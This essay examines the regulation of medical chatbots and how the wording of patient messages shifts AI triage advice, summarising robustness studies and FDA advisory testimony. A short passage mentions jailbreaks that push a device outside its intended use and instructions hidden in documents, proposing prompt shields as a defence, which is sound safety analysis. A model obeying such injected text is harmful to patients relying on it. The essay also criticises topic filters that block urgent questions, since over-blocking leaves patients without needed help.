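The approaches differ most on general chatbots. A workable compromise might keep the maker's claims as the main test but count a product's design as a claim. A company that builds a feature for importing blood test results has shown more medical intent than one that offers an empty text box, regardless of any disclaimer. US law already allows the FDA to infer intent from a product's design.

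### How the chatbots of 2026 describe themselves

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and wellness apps. According to Nguyen, OpenAI designed it to support medical care, not replace it, and does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment. That wording closely follows the legal definition of a device but omits preventing and mitigating disease, which the definition also covers. For example, a user who connects her records and asks how to avoid another asthma attack is asking about prevention.

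In 2024 the glucose-sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter sensors that analyses users' data and makes personalised recommendations. Dexcom relies on describing these as "wellness" recommendations, and told MedTech Dive that the feature did not need FDA review before launch.

Companies that sell to clinicians often keep to administrative work or following up on established guidelines. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, described most generative tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". In Europe, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not certified medical devices. According to *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, even language models marketed for medical use typically lack the validation that clinical work requires.

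Commercial chatbots remained outside the FDA's oversight in September 2026, MedTech Dive reported. The agency's August discussion paper deals with products that are already devices, so it doesn't extend to these chatbots. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said both broad and narrower guidance on generative AI will follow, according to Mondaq. The agency also plans guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices, but the Department of Health and Human Services didn't say whether a policy on generative AI in mental health was being developed.

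Courts may act before regulators do. When ChatGPT Health launched, OpenAI was facing seven lawsuits in California over GPT-4o, an earlier general model. The allegations included wrongful death and assisted suicide. A court could find the company liable in those cases without deciding whether ChatGPT is a medical device.

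## How the wording of a question changes the advice

A user's prompt can make a general chatbot act like a medical device. Its wording can also change the chatbot's advice on a single medical question, because the user's words are its only information about the case, and two people with the same illness rarely describe it the same way.

Users can change a question's style without changing the facts, add false information, leave out relevant details, or tell the model how to answer. Choosing wording or instructions to get a better answer is called "prompt engineering", but most patients change the prompt without meaning to. Ideally, a model would ignore the style, challenge false information, ask for missing details and follow any sensible instructions.

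### Three messages about one chest pain

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has had a tight chest and an aching jaw for 40 minutes. She is sweating, and she takes tablets for high blood pressure. She may be having a heart attack. The table is an invented illustration of what a model might plausibly advise.

| Her message | What differs | Possible advice |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm 58 and take tablets for high blood pressure. My chest has felt tight and my jaw has ached for 40 minutes, and I'm sweating. What should I do?" | Calm and complete | Call an ambulance now |
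| "sorry prob being silly!! im 58, on blood presure tablets, chest tight + jaw aching 40 mins now, sweating like mad. what should i do??" | Same facts, anxious and misspelt | See a doctor today; it could be anxiety |
| "Jaw ache, think I've been grinding my teeth. What should I do?" | Most facts missing, wrong explanation added | Take a painkiller and book a dentist |

The calm and anxious messages contain the same facts, so any difference in the advice would be an error in the model. The message about grinding teeth is harder to judge. Most people who send it probably just have a sore jaw, and a painkiller and a visit to the dentist would suit them, but the model should ask about other symptoms before answering.

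### Same facts, different style

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested how style affects triage advice. They took about 200 patient messages from a set of invented cancer cases and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions, and made nine altered versions of each. In some versions, software added typing errors or extra spaces, or changed the capitalization. In others, a language model made the tone anxious or dramatic, or swapped or removed the patient's gender. The researchers left out conditions for which gender matters, such as ovarian cancer.

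GPT-4, two sizes of Llama-3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered the messages. The smaller Llama-3 then labelled each answer by whether it told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other resource.

A model can answer the same message differently each time, so the researchers first measured how often the advice changed when they repeated a message exactly. For example, if the advice changed in 10% of exact repeats and 17% of misspelt versions, the typing errors would account for the extra seven percentage points. The table gives this difference for the advice on managing at home.

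| Alteration | Extra changes in advice (points) | Extra cases wrongly told to manage at home (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Anxious tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Average accuracy hardly changed, so a company that checked only the average would have missed the problem. The models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men after the software inserted extra spaces. Gourabathina and colleagues found similar gaps when they removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender each model inferred.

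The figures for tone may be too high, because a rewrite can alter the facts by accident. The dramatic versions were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, so they may have added content. In a later study by another team, a doctor checked 60 rewrites that a language model had produced under strict instructions to preserve the facts, and found that eight (13%) had changed the content or the urgency. That share is about the size of the effect of dramatic tone. Accidental changes to the facts can't explain the effect of extra spaces, though.

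Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, added ten doctors for comparison and tested GPT-4o and four open models. GPT-4o matched the doctors' majority view 91.7% of the time on unaltered cases, but 10 percentage points less often when the cases were rewritten in a dramatic tone. Because rewriting can accidentally change a case's meaning, the researchers also looked separately at cases in which the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. On these cases, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across the changes to tone and gender, and two of the open models lost 13 or more. The doctors' accuracy barely changed, as expected, because the researchers had selected cases where the doctors' majority recommendation had not changed.

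In the 2025 study, the altered messages led to too little care. In the 2026 study, most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than doctors did, and altered wording often made this worse. A manufacturer therefore can't solve the problem by making every answer more cautious.

Newer models may be less affected by wording. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave 60 triage cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each case came in its original, orderly wording and in a patient's wording with the same facts. The team had a doctor check the rewrites and replaced the eight faulty ones. The models answered either with a letter on a four-level scale of urgency or in their own words. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 then placed the free-text answers on the scale.

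| Wording | Accuracy with a letter | Accuracy in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's | 84.4% | 78.7% |

The patient's wording had no consistent effect on accuracy, raising it by about three points in one format and lowering it by about two in the other. The comparison is slightly confounded because the original letter format also did not allow clarifying questions and required a confidence score. Average accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out, as it did in 2025.

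### A wrong explanation in the question

Patients often add a guess about the cause of their symptoms, and relatives may offer a reassuring one. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study in which Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the effect of such reassurance on ChatGPT Health. When a message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the triage advice for borderline cases was more likely to shift, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). If the advice would otherwise have shifted in 10% of cases, that ratio would raise the figure to about 57%, with an interval from 29% to 80%. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

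In the same study, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of emergencies in 33 of 64 answers, the widely reported 51.6%. The answers covered 16 versions of each of four cases. The versions differed in the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message contained an anchoring remark, presumably the relatives' reassurance. ChatGPT Health was wrong once on the four plain versions, so the added details may have caused many of the errors, although four answers are too few to be sure.

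Other models differ widely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models on all 16 versions of each of two of these emergencies, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, using descriptions that gave symptoms but no test results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care all 32 times. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 16 times, and its advice varied most when the anchoring remark was present. A hospital that changes its supplier could gain or lose this weakness without changing its own instructions.

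Models seem better at rejecting a patient's dangerous plan than a mistaken guess about the cause of symptoms. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases they had written, in which a patient opens with a vague message and reveals more over later turns. When patients announced an unsafe plan, such as drinking alcohol or sleeping off the symptoms, the models corrected it in eight of nine conversations. But when a patient wrote that vomiting was "maybe food poisoning", all three models began with home care and warnings that suited food poisoning or dehydration. The patient turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin. One of the faulty drafts in Biro's simulation contained much the same mistake.

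An explicit instruction to catch unsafe plans raised the number caught from eight of nine to nine of nine. There was little room for improvement, so we can infer almost nothing from this about whether a cautionary prompt would help with subtler false details.

### What patients leave out

Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public (preprint 2025; *Nature Medicine* 2026). Hua and colleagues report that the models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and reports that people using them did no better than a control group without AI.

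So about 60 out of 100 people missed a correct answer that the model could have given. Some presumably left out a symptom. Others may have received the right suggestion and passed over it, as some of the doctors in Chanda's dermatology study did. The two percentages don't show how many people made each mistake. Better questions would help people who omit facts, while people who overlook the answer need a shorter and clearer one.

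No one seems to have published a repeat of this trial with 2026 models. Hua and colleagues used 2026 models, but with scripted patients. In nine of 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The other three, the only ones that opened with "chest hurt", prompted immediate warnings and questions. The woman who writes only about her jaw would be unlikely to get that response.

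The right question can also come too late in a response. In reply to the message about food poisoning, ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, listed bland foods and warning signs first, and its question about "major medical conditions" came near the end. A patient who felt very ill might have stopped reading by then.

How much an omission matters depends on what is left out. *How user framing affects medical AI reliability*, a trade summary of a separate study, reports that accuracy fell most when questions lacked examination findings or test results. A patient at home often has neither. A good interview can still help a lot, though. In a 1975 study cited by Hua and colleagues, the referral letter and the history alone led to the finally accepted diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients.

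### Telling the model how to answer

Clinicians can ask for a format, give the model a role or request step-by-step reasoning. Few studies seem to examine the prompts that clinicians write themselves, so most of the evidence comes from prompts written by researchers. Goh's trial doesn't isolate the effect of instructions, because the researchers' prompt also supplied the whole case.

Asking for a single-letter answer instead of free text can change a model's advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave each of five models the same case of severe asthma, 25 times in each format. In free text, every model correctly recommended emergency care every time. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 picked the emergency option four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. The two Claude models picked it every time.

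Free text is not necessarily safer. On the four emergencies from the ChatGPT Health study, six models underestimated the urgency in 21% of answers when they responded to the patient's wording by choosing a letter, and in 50% when they responded in free text. All the free-text errors were recommendations to be seen the same day, a level missing from the scale, so the judges had to choose between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now". A doctor who reviewed 23 difficult answers from the wider set of cases considered 20 of them safe. Some of the apparent danger therefore came from the scoring, but a patient with severe asthma who is told to be seen "today" may still wait until the afternoon.

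More elaborate prompts don't reliably improve triage either. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested six models on cases in which information arrived in stages, comparing a plain prompt with alternatives that apparently included requests for explicit reasoning. Four models did worse with every alternative than with the plain prompt, while the other two, both smaller models, each improved slightly with one alternative. The two models that did best when given the whole case at once agreed less with the reference answers at later stages than at an early one, so adding facts one at a time may not fix a conversation that began badly.

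Assigning the model a role, such as "you are an emergency doctor", is also popular. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) cites studies in which roles influenced how models reason, but the effect can be good or bad. A doctor who wants the model to act as a specialist should at least compare its answer with one given without the role.

### What the FDA heard in 2024

Deloitte consultants Anil Bhatta and Sandhya Polu spoke about prompts at the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2024, recorded in the agency's unedited transcript, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). Bhatta described three risks: the model may misinterpret a prompt, or a patient at home may misinterpret the answer; someone may "jailbreak" the device, getting it to produce output outside its intended use; and doctors may rely on it too much.

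Polu proposed that manufacturers could restrict what users ask with "prompt shields", check that each input suits the device, limit the input's length, filter the output, and write system prompts that keep answers on topic. Her example of an unsuitable input was asking a continuous glucose monitor about a breathing problem.

That example shows why filtering by topic is dangerous. Abnormal breathing can be a sign of ketoacidosis, and in the vomiting case that Hua and colleagues wrote, it was one of the clues that the patient needed urgent care. A filter that rejected the question as off topic would block one of the most important messages a person with diabetes could send. Refusing to diagnose the problem but still showing emergency instructions would be safer.

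McCarty (2024), in *Hazards of prompt engineering a concern for regulation of GenAI*, credited the controls to Bhatta and wrote of "inadvertent" jailbreaks caused by poor prompting, but in the transcript Bhatta blamed jailbreaks on malicious attacks. This difference matters because a patient who drifts off topic needs help getting back, while an attacker needs to be stopped. Manufacturers also have to guard separately against hostile instructions that can be hidden in documents and messages.

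Neither consultant presented data on how well the controls work. According to the FDA transcript, Noah Zimmerman of the company Tempus AI had told the committee the previous day that a device's errors can vary with the prompt, the user's interpretation and the setting. He wanted the agency to modernise its database of device incidents to handle this variation.

### Controls and what they take from a skilled user

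A fixed form asks everyone the same questions, which reduces the effect of style and catches many omissions. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) tested a similar approach, a chatbot that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. In simulated conversations, the right flowchart was among the chatbot's top three choices 95.3% of the time, and it followed the charts with 99.1% accuracy across varied styles of conversation. If that accuracy applies to each step, the chatbot would still make a mistake in about 9% of conversations that use a ten-question chart. Choosing the wrong chart is a larger worry, because the woman with the sore jaw could answer every question on a toothache chart correctly and never mention her chest.

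Forms frustrate skilled users most when they have no box for the important fact, such as the steroid tablets in the insulin example. One free-text field at the end would give users some freedom to add such facts, but the advice would again depend on how they worded them.

A locked system prompt standardises the instructions around the user's words without changing the words themselves. Hua and colleagues found some support for this approach. They added a standing instruction to ask a few important questions first, correct unsafe plans, direct the patient to the right level of care and write a summary for the clinician. The number of conversations in which the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions fell from nine of 12 to none, and the number that produced a summary rose from none to ten. However, only one model in three asked about long-term illness or medicines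 at the start of the vomiting case. The researchers also scored the conversations on much the same steps as their instruction set out, and they ran each conversation only once.

Instructions alone failed in Weissman's emergencies, so a manufacturer may also need tightly constrained prompts and checks on each draft, as in Limbic's Unpacked.

The drawback is that a skilled user, like the doctors in Groningen, can't see or correct a bad instruction in the system prompt. Manufacturers could let clinicians read the prompt but not edit it. A doctor who found the instruction "keep replies brief" would then know why the warnings were missing.

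Clarifying questions are the most direct way to address what patients leave out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the free-text answers to the four emergencies made more urgent care depend on something the patient should check or report. A single-answer test can't credit this advice, but in a real conversation the patient could reply. No trial seems to have shown that clarifying questions close the gap Bean found, and patients may answer them badly too.

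Compulsory questions waste an expert's time when she has already supplied the facts, and they could be dangerous in an emergency. The software could let professionals skip them and limit patients to two or three. For the message about the jaw, asking "Do you have any chest discomfort, sweating or trouble breathing?" would be more useful than a long questionnaire about teeth.

The FDA's 2026 paper proposes both repeated-run and paraphrase tests, which require nothing from the user because the manufacturer performs them before release. Repeated runs alone are not enough. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, a change of tone lowered accuracy even though each model answered every message three times and the researchers took the majority answer.

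The tests need to be fairly large. If the advice changes in 5% of identical repeats and 12% of paraphrases, the difference could be chance with 100 messages but would be fairly clear with 400. A stable model can also be inaccurate. MedGemma, one of the open models in *Sense and Sensitivity*, lost at most 3.6 points when the wording changed, but it had the lowest accuracy to begin with. Agreement between models doesn't prove accuracy either, because the six models in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* agreed with one another more than with the reference answers.

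Training does not limit a skilled user's freedom and should help her use it. The evidence that training works is weak because the Lahore trials included no untrained doctors for comparison. Pranav Rajpurkar, who had studied 227 radiologists, told the FDA's committee that the benefit of AI help varied enormously between them. He thought training would be important but placed much of the responsibility on developers and their interfaces. That seems right, especially for the public, because a course can teach doctors to paste in the whole history, but frightened patients can't be expected to remember that kind of training.

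Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham told the FDA's committee that he wants a record of the inputs, outputs and corrections for high-risk devices, so that his hospital can investigate failures. This is sensible, although he offered no study showing that logs reduce harm. A useful log would have to include the user's message, the system prompt, the retrieved records and the model version.

If a hospital logs every prompt and can read them all, a doctor may hesitate to type "I don't understand this result", even though the hospital should want her to ask. To make doctors less reluctant, hospitals could give investigators access to the logs only after an incident, and use anonymised samples for routine checks.
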